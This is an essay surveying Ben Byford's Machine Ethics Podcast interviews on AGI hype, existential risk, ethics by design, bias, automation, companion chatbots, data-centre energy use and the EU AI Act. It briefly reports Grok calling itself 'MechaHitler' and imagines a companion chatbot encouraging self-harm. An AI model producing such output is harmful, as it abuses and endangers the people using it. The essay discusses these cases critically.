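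El-Sheikh thinks that LLMs are an excellent way to talk to a computer, but that AGI is impossible and executives use references to films to sell it. Miles had addressed part of this complaint in 2021, when he said that most of science fiction's predictions fail, but that every major prediction about technology that came true once sounded like science fiction, so the resemblance is no reason to reject a prediction. The resemblance is no reason to believe a prediction either, and anyone who promises AGI still has to provide better evidence than references to films.

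David Gerard, who produces the newsletter *Pivot to AI*, is harsher. The notes for his October 2026 episode of the Machine Ethics Podcast list "bubble economics", uses for empty data centres, "AI doomers" and "the cult of AI and effective altruism". Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and some of its members prioritise AI risk. The notes don't give Gerard's reasoning, but Stupid Sexy Privacy, another podcast that interviewed him, summarises his view that the AI bubble, like crypto, is a scam funded by venture capitalists.

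In an episode about the book *The AI Con*, by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, KQED explained that "boosters" expect AI to bring utopia and "doomers" expect it to bring collapse or extinction. Miles fits both. He told Byford that a well-aligned AGI could end poverty and that humanity could lose everything to a badly aligned one. Some sceptics suspect that talk of extinction is a kind of advertising, since a product that could end the world must be powerful. That might explain why a chief executive would warn of extinction, but it doesn't affect whether the warning is true.

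"Hype" can mean that AI companies are worth less than investors pay for them, or that AI systems can do less than their makers say. In Carnegie Endowment's *AI's Biggest Skeptic Sees a Bubble*, interviewer Jon Bateman distinguished critics such as Gary Marcus, who consider LLMs a technical dead end, from those who say the economics don't work. He asked whether believing in a bubble means believing the technology is bad. It doesn't, and El-Sheikh himself pointed out that the internet proved useful after the dot-com crash.

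Share prices gave the sceptics some support in late 2026. The PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November, as 24/7 Wall St. (December 2026) reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...*. The sceptics had predicted a fall like this, though it doesn't show how much the companies are really worth. El-Sheikh had also said that the chipmaker Nvidia would be fine even if the bubble burst, because it makes so much money from the boom. But Nvidia's sales show how much companies are spending on AI, and the sceptics' complaint is that those companies earn little from it.

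The evidence on capability is against the sceptics, and LLMs have clearly not stalled. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (METR, November 2026) found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Most of the tasks involve software, so the results can't settle El-Sheikh's argument that AI won't replace nurses. A business may also need a system that succeeds much more than half the time.

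These results have made two of Byford's own comments outdated. In *96. 2024 in review with Karin Rudolph and Ben Byford* (Byford and Rudolph, 2024), he raised the idea, common that December, that LLMs had reached a plateau. This was more a hope than a forecast, because he wanted companies to compete on environmental impact instead. In November 2025 he went further and told El-Sheikh it was intuitive that models wouldn't keep improving with more data and computing power. One of his reasons was that AI-generated text would pollute the training data, so that a model would end up listening to itself "like a big echo". Any such pollution did not stop models from improving over the following year.

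### Where Byford stands

Byford has long had doubts about AGI. After the Miles interview he told listeners that he was less certain than Miles that anyone would achieve it, though he admired Miles's devotion to making it go well. In 2025 he told El-Sheikh that an AGI solving everyone's problems seemed far-fetched. Even if it arrived, he said, society isn't set up for such a sudden change, and whoever controlled it would become a "super God person". Miles had set aside this risk of long-term misuse.

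Byford discussed existential risk with Karin Rudolph, a Bristol consultant on AI ethics, in *84. Review of 2023 with Karin Rudolph* (Byford and Rudolph, 2024). The transcript doesn't label the speakers, but the wording often makes clear who is talking. Byford called 2023 the year of existential risk. That March, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Rudolph was glad that the letter had started a public discussion, but she didn't want existential risk to be the main priority. She took catastrophes short of extinction more seriously, such as an AI failure that cuts off the energy supply or a cyberattack that brings down the banks.

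They also talked about TESCREAL, an acronym for a group of beliefs that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in what people do now. Critics such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru use the term for what they see as the ideology behind the pursuit of AGI. Byford found the acronym "horrible" and the combination of beliefs almost religious. He agreed with Rudolph that it shouldn't drive policy, because there are "lots of things that we need to do now". That is a reasonable objection to TESCREAL, but it doesn't answer Miles's argument. His weather forecaster would be dangerous whatever its makers believed about the distant future, and he expects humanity to succeed or fail with AGI within a century.

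In the December 2024 review, Byford said of existential risk and AI ethics, "I care about both of those things", and he thought the two camps shouldn't be at war. He does not explicitly rank present harms above extinction in any of these conversations, but his practical priorities are clearer. When Miles suggested in 2021 that an aligned AGI could take care of climate change and poverty, Byford wanted people to look after the world in the meantime, because "we shouldn't die before we get there". His 2025 complaint to Oliver Bridge about the attention given to alignment also suggests a concern with present problems. He told Fischer in 2026 that he was mostly worried about jobs disappearing faster than society could adapt, and about criminals getting better tools. He had talked to his family about agreeing on a secret password to guard against scams.

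Byford has therefore put present harms first since at least 2021. His view of how a disaster could happen has changed more. He asked Miles where a machine's drive would come from, and five years later he thought a machine with no drive could do great damage if people gave it enough access.

A May 2026 interview with Byford is titled *Capitalism Might Be the Real AI Problem*, though the phrase may be the interviewer's. His comments on the podcast are more specific. When Rudolph worried in the 2023 review about a spam filter that buries a small company's messages, Byford replied that AI was only the tool and the real problem was monopoly, because a few firms control how people communicate. He told Fischer that he expected one winner in AI too, probably backed by a company such as Google or Microsoft. He also said that everyone should have a basic standard of living before people work on extending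 lifespans, and that he could do more good with technology if he didn't have a mortgage.

Schneier on Security's *Separating AI’s Technological Problems from Its Capitalism Problems* (2026) bases a reform programme on a similar distinction. It calls for governments to tax profits adequately, enforce antitrust law, and make technology companies pay the energy and environmental costs of AI. These reforms could help with monopoly and perhaps lost jobs. They wouldn't fix a badly specified goal, since a publicly owned weather forecaster could be as dangerous as a private one, but they might give engineers more time to find the mistake. Miles told Byford that a safe design which needs twice the computing power is little use if a competitor builds the unsafe version first.

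## Responsible design and the harms of AI in use

Most organisations that use AI want to add a chatbot to a website or automate part of an office, not build an AGI, and Byford's design advice suits these projects. His HumAIn Podcast interview, *How to Repair Trust and Enable Ethics by Design for Machine Learning*, is about ethics by design, which means dealing with ethical problems while making a product instead of checking for them at the end.

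### Byford's advice to designers

Byford wants teams to ask why they are using AI at all before they start. In *Algorithmic discrimination with Damien Williams* (Byford and Williams, 2021), he described a team that thinks about the people its system is meant to help but forgets another group it will also affect. He said in *Responsible AI strategy with Olivia Gambelin* (Byford and Gambelin, 2024) that a company also has to work out what makes sense for its own sector and people.

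He pictures the work, once it begins, as a pipeline from the data to the finished product, with points where the team stops to do ethical work. He suggested that if a company has no ethics team, its quality assurance staff, who already test its software, could track whether this happens.

In *Autonomy AI with Adir Ben-Yehuda* (Byford and Ben-Yehuda, 2025), Byford listed several points at which a company can change what users of an LLM see. It can alter the training data, adjust the model after its main training, block a question before it reaches the model, or hide a bad answer. He and Ben-Yehuda were discussing Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, shortly after the chatbot called itself "MechaHitler". Byford suspected the training material, and Ben-Yehuda thought Grok lacked guardrails. xAI blamed instructions it had given the chatbot, so a team should also check the instructions it gives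 a model.

Byford thinks a maker's responsibility continues after release. He used to finish his talks by telling developers that "I'm just making the thing" was no excuse, and he traced that excuse to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He also warns that well-meaning people can build harmful systems because they haven't thought about everything that goes into them.

This is sensible, but Byford is clearer about when to think than about what to do next. If a tester finds, a week before launch, that a recruitment tool marks down anyone who has taken time off to care for a relative, someone has to decide whether to delay the launch. Byford doesn't say who should decide, or how much harm should be enough to stop a release.

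Byford's talk for Develop is billed as advice to games developers on what they should do about AI. One of his best examples of a difficult choice is the game AI Dungeon, which used an early LLM to improvise a story with the player, who could take it anywhere, including into sexual and taboo subjects. After a backlash, its makers added restrictions that Byford thought were too strict for anything interesting to happen. He saw this as a very difficult question of how far to trust adults with their own well-being.

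Marc Steen, a researcher at the Dutch organisation TNO, has a more definite procedure. The notes to *Doing Ethics with Marc Steen* (Byford and Steen, 2023) mention a three-step process, which Steen sets out in his book *Ethics for People Who Work in Tech*. First, the team lists the ethical issues its project might raise. It then discusses them with people inside and outside the organisation, including those the system will affect. Finally, it makes a decision, tries it out, and goes back to the first step if the trial turns up something new.

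For example, a council might want software to assess claims for disability benefits. The team's list might include unexplained cuts and health conditions that vary from week to week. Claimants might then point out a problem the team had missed, such as a form that covers only a person's best days. The council could change the form, let the software recommend awards but not refusals, and test it in one district before deciding whether to continue.

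Steen's second step improves on Byford's advice because it doesn't rely on developers to imagine everyone they might hurt. But the council can still hear the claimants and then ignore them. Neither Steen's process nor Byford's advice gives the people affected any power to stop a project.

### Whether ethics pays

All this work takes paid staff time. Olivia Gambelin, who advises companies and wrote the book *Responsible AI*, calls this work a strategy for good business. She told Byford that companies which take ethics seriously gain a long-term advantage because their products fit better with how society works.

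She distinguishes two ways a company can use a value such as privacy. It can focus on risk and ask how to stop its users' data from leaking, or focus on innovation and ask how to design for privacy from the start, which might lead to a product that people choose for its privacy. She thinks a mature company does both.

Gambelin also separates responsible AI from AI ethics. For her, responsible AI is an umbrella term for running AI well, and a company can do that without addressing ethics, for example by making sure staff can use the tools it buys. Byford sees it "the other way around", with AI ethics as the whole subject. He suspects that the term "responsible AI" caught on because people are put off by the word "ethics". Gambelin uses her distinction in meetings that are stuck on a dilemma, where it is useful. But it also lets a company call itself responsible because its AI projects run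 smoothly, regardless of how they affect people outside the company.

Byford asked Gambelin what would stop a company from using her methods for bad ends. He said this had happened to user experience design, which began as a way to build better things for people and now helps companies manipulate them. Gambelin replied that manipulation works only in the short term, and that young people no longer use Facebook. The example is weak because Facebook's owner, Meta, also owns Instagram, so it can lose young people from one product and keep them on another. Gambelin added that catching bad actors was a job for regulators and non-profits. That is fair, but it means the business case for ethics covers only companies that already want to behave well.

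In *Careful technology with Rachel Coldicutt* (Byford and Coldicutt, 2025), Coldicutt, who runs the research consultancy Careful Industries, said that clients increasingly expect ethical work to be free and that the people who do it are disappearing from budgets. One person told her it had never occurred to them that she would need money. Byford recognised this from his own talks and workshops. He said that some of his unpaid work was promotion, but that he was also trying to help people, and "I also need to live".

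Gambelin and Coldicutt could both be right, because they describe different customers. Gambelin's clients work in sensitive markets and are terrified of ending up in the news, so they will pay to avoid mistakes. A company whose mistakes harm people with little money or influence has much less reason to pay. All three speakers sell ethical advice, so none of them is neutral. Gambelin said that outside consultants are neutral because they aren't after a promotion, but they want clients to hire them again.

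Coldicutt proposes that ethical technologists organise, almost like a union, instead of competing for small grants. By her figures, technology companies spent at least €113 million lobbying in Brussels in 2021, far more than civil society could match. She had tried to fund such a movement and failed. Byford liked the idea of a loose association, but neither of them said who would pay for it.

### Bias

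Damien Williams, then a doctoral student at Virginia Tech, studies how assumptions about people get into machines. One of his examples is the airport body scanner. An operator looks at a passenger and presses a button for male or female, and the scanner flags any shape it isn't programmed to treat as normal for that sex. Transgender passengers therefore get searched more often. So do people who wear a colostomy bag, which sits at about the height where someone might carry a weapon. Williams said guards had burst these bags several times during searches.

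He also described American states that use algorithms to set disability benefits. Some people lost a large part of their income although their condition hadn't changed, and they couldn't find out why. The American Civil Liberties Union had to sue to see how the programs worked. Byford said it sounded like "a bad situation from the get-go" to tell people that an algorithm had changed their payments and they could do nothing about it.

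Developers often propose to reduce bias with more varied data. Byford asked Williams whether face recognition would be a good idea if the data represented more people and American policing were less biased. Williams answered that the policing would have to change first, because better data would help a camera pick him out of a crowd, but police would still point it mostly at people who looked like him.

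Suppose, for illustration, that a system wrongly matches one in every 1,000 innocent people, whatever their skin colour. If police scan 20,000 innocent people in a mainly Black district and 2,000 in a mainly white district of the same size, it will wrongly match about 20 people in the first and two in the second. A test of the software would find no bias, yet police would be ten times as likely to stop an innocent person in the first district. Byford compared the system to a big lens that police point at the people they already suspect.

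This is also a problem for his advice about pipelines, because the team could follow all of it and the harm would still happen. To prevent the harm, the team would have to refuse to sell the system to some customers, or the government would have to restrict how police use it.

### Work

John Danaher, a law lecturer at the National University of Ireland, Galway, thinks losing jobs to machines could be good. In *Automation and Utopia with John Danaher* (Byford and Danaher, 2020), he argued that work is bad for most people and getting worse, partly because technology lets employers watch their staff and hire them for short, insecure periods. He admitted that he likes his own job, mainly because nobody enforces its conditions very strictly.

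Danaher thinks people in a world without work would need another source of income and something worthwhile to do. His book *Automation and Utopia* concentrates on the second need. He thinks a good life requires people to be satisfied and to do things of real value, such as helping others or adding to knowledge. Machines could threaten this by doing those things better. People could respond by merging with technology to keep up, which he calls the cyborg utopia, or by finding meaning in games and other virtual worlds. He cautiously prefers the virtual option.

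Byford wasn't convinced by either future. He said afterwards that both seemed "almost polarizing" and didn't match how he felt as a human being, though he allowed that this might be naive. He also opposed a robot tax, which would make companies pay when they replace workers with machines. As a programmer, he couldn't see how a law would define what to tax, since one program with no body might do work for many companies. Danaher agreed, and added that the tax would discourage automation he might welcome. Byford's objection about definition is a good one, but a government could avoid the problem by taxing profits instead. Byford didn't propose another way to support people who lose their jobs.

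Adir Ben-Yehuda runs AutonomyAI, which automates front-end programming, the work of building the parts of software that users see and click on. In July 2025 he said that its agents save about 70% of the work on a task at first, and 90% by the twentieth run, because they learn from the customer's code. At 90%, a ten-hour task takes one hour, so a company would need ten times as much front-end work to keep all its programmers busy.

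Byford asked whether the product was taking people's jobs or would create more work overall. Ben-Yehuda said his aim was to free engineers for more interesting problems, but that his intentions hardly mattered, because any company that can do more with fewer people will try to. He expected the short term to be bad and the long term to be good, as he thought it had been after the Industrial Revolution. He was more worried about his nine-year-old son and had advised him to become a plumber.

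Gambelin had been more reassuring seven months earlier. She said that people who know their subject and ask good questions would do well. She couldn't build a website with ChatGPT, she said, because she wouldn't know where to start, but Ben-Yehuda's son was already building websites with AI tools.

Byford told Ben-Yehuda that he could imagine either a renaissance in which people dream up new things and make them, or a world that isn't ready and comes "crashing down really quickly". In his closing remarks he called his view pessimistic. He said it felt as if people were scrabbling for scraps and knowledge workers were doomed, and he hoped to find a guest with a more optimistic vision. These remarks are gloomier than anything he told Danaher, perhaps because the jobs he now expected to change dramatically included web design, teaching and games, all of which he has done himself.

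### Creative work and copyright

Guy Gadney's company, Charisma.ai, uses AI to put people inside interactive stories and has worked for Warner Bros and the BBC. The notes to *New forms of story telling with Guy Gadney* (Byford and Gadney, 2024) nevertheless list copyright infringement and "an unprecedented redistribution of wealth away from the cultural industries".

Infringement and redistribution are separate complaints: the first is about whether a company may copy books or pictures to train a model, and the second is about who earns money afterwards. If a company paid every illustrator whose work it used, it would have dealt with the infringement complaint, but those illustrators could still lose future commissions to its model. A single payment for training data might be poor compensation for that loss. Byford and Gambelin had discussed paying artists for training data in their review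 of 2022, but neither episode's notes show Byford's position on it.

### Companion chatbots

Giulia Trojano, a competition lawyer who has also studied AI ethics, is worried about chatbots that companies sell as friends or partners. In *Companion AI with Giulia Trojano* (Byford and Trojano, 2025), she used Replika as her main example. The company marketed it as a soulmate who would always be there, and the free version repeatedly prompted users to pay for sexual content. After Italy's data protection regulator investigated the risk to children, the company removed erotic roleplay, and some users said their companions had been "lobotomized".

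Trojano argues that users think they are in a relationship but have no control over it, because the company can change the companion overnight or go bankrupt. She has proposed, partly as a provocation, that users should be able to download their companions and keep them. Byford had the same idea but noticed that it relies on people to be responsible. Also, if a companion on a user's laptop starts encouraging someone to harm themselves, the company can't correct it as it could a version on its own servers.

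She doesn't want to ban companions. Some people who can't easily leave the house say a chatbot comforts them, and nobody has followed users long enough to know whether it helps. She would rather have more youth clubs and other free places to meet. Byford took a firmer view of the lack of evidence and thought it was too early to charge people for products that "haven't very well been tested". The law treats adults as responsible, but he doubted that this made the products safe for all of them.

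General chatbots can have the same effect. Trojano mentioned a lawsuit against OpenAI over the death of a boy who first used ChatGPT for homework and later confided in it. OpenAI had just introduced parental controls, which she thought might also be meant to prevent a stricter law in California. She also said such controls can give companies a reason to watch users more closely.

Advertising alarmed Byford most. A search engine shows a page of links, but a chatbot gives one answer and can sound like a friend. He called advertising in that setting "very insidious" and thought companies or governments could use the same methods to push political ideas. Trojano said Meta was about to use people's conversations with its chatbots to personalise advertisements in most countries, so the commercial part of Byford's fear was already coming true.

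### Energy and water

In the hundredth episode of the Machine Ethics Podcast, on AI and the environment, four specialists discussed data centres' energy use and the strain they put on water supplies, according to the show's notes. Many data centres evaporate water to cool their computers, so the same building can do much more damage in a dry region than in a wet one. If a company reports only its total water use, readers can't tell how much damage it does.

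The specialists also compared generative AI with other kinds of machine learning and discussed the use of AI to find fossil fuels. An efficient program that helped an oil company open a new field could do far more damage than its own electricity use does. Their remedies ranged from choosing a web host that runs on renewable energy to laws on carbon and energy reporting. According to the notes, responsible AI must include the environment.

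In the Coldicutt interview, Byford publicly suggested for the first time that workers who care about the environment form something like a union in each industry and change it from inside. He thinks it is unfair to ask people to save electricity at home while the businesses they work for carry on as before. He had not worked out the details, but such groups might achieve more than customers can by changing web host, since employees can see what their company buys and could together refuse to go along with it.

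### From building AI to using it

Generative AI also changed what clients asked Byford, from how to make AI systems to whether and how to use them. He told Gambelin in December 2024 that the two of them had spent years thinking about how to build AI responsibly, but that once a few big companies released their products, it felt as if everyone had "sidestepped responsible AI".

Gambelin had noticed the same thing. She used to assume every company had AI, and realised only after ChatGPT that hardly any did. She now thinks how people use a system often matters more than how it works.

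The topics of the yearly reviews changed in a similar way. The 2022 review, with Gambelin, covered what goes into a model, including artists' work and biased pictures, and when ChatGPT breaks down. By the 2024 review, with Karin Rudolph, the topics included AI agents with conflicting goals, advertising, disinformation and "shadow AI", which is AI that staff use without their employer's approval. The 2025 review, with the digital sociologist Lisa Talia Moretti, covered AI's effects on the wider public. Its topics included "slop", or worthless machine-made content, explicit images from Grok, and campaigns against data centres.

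AI literacy, another topic of the 2025 review, means knowing enough about AI to use it sensibly. Trojano feared that people who get one confident answer from a chatbot will forget how to judge sources. Byford, playing devil's advocate, said that instead of the old search skills, people might need to learn to question the chatbot like an opponent and keep asking where it got its information. But this still depends on knowing how to judge a source, because without that people can't do much with the chatbot's reply.

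On regulation, Byford wants companies to show what they have done and answer for it, instead of assuring people that they are nice. He told Gambelin that the EU AI Act was the best structured of the new laws and that anyone who deals with the EU would have to look at it. The act came into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. From February 2025, it banned a few uses, such as social scoring, and required companies to teach their staff about AI. Rules for the makers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025. The rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment, were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed to delay them.

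Gambelin also expects customers to improve the technology by demanding better products from the companies that sell it. A large bank might be able to do this, but a small business that pays a monthly fee for one of a handful of chatbots has little bargaining power. If Byford is right that a few big companies now decide what everyone else has to accept, small businesses will depend on regulators to make demands for them.
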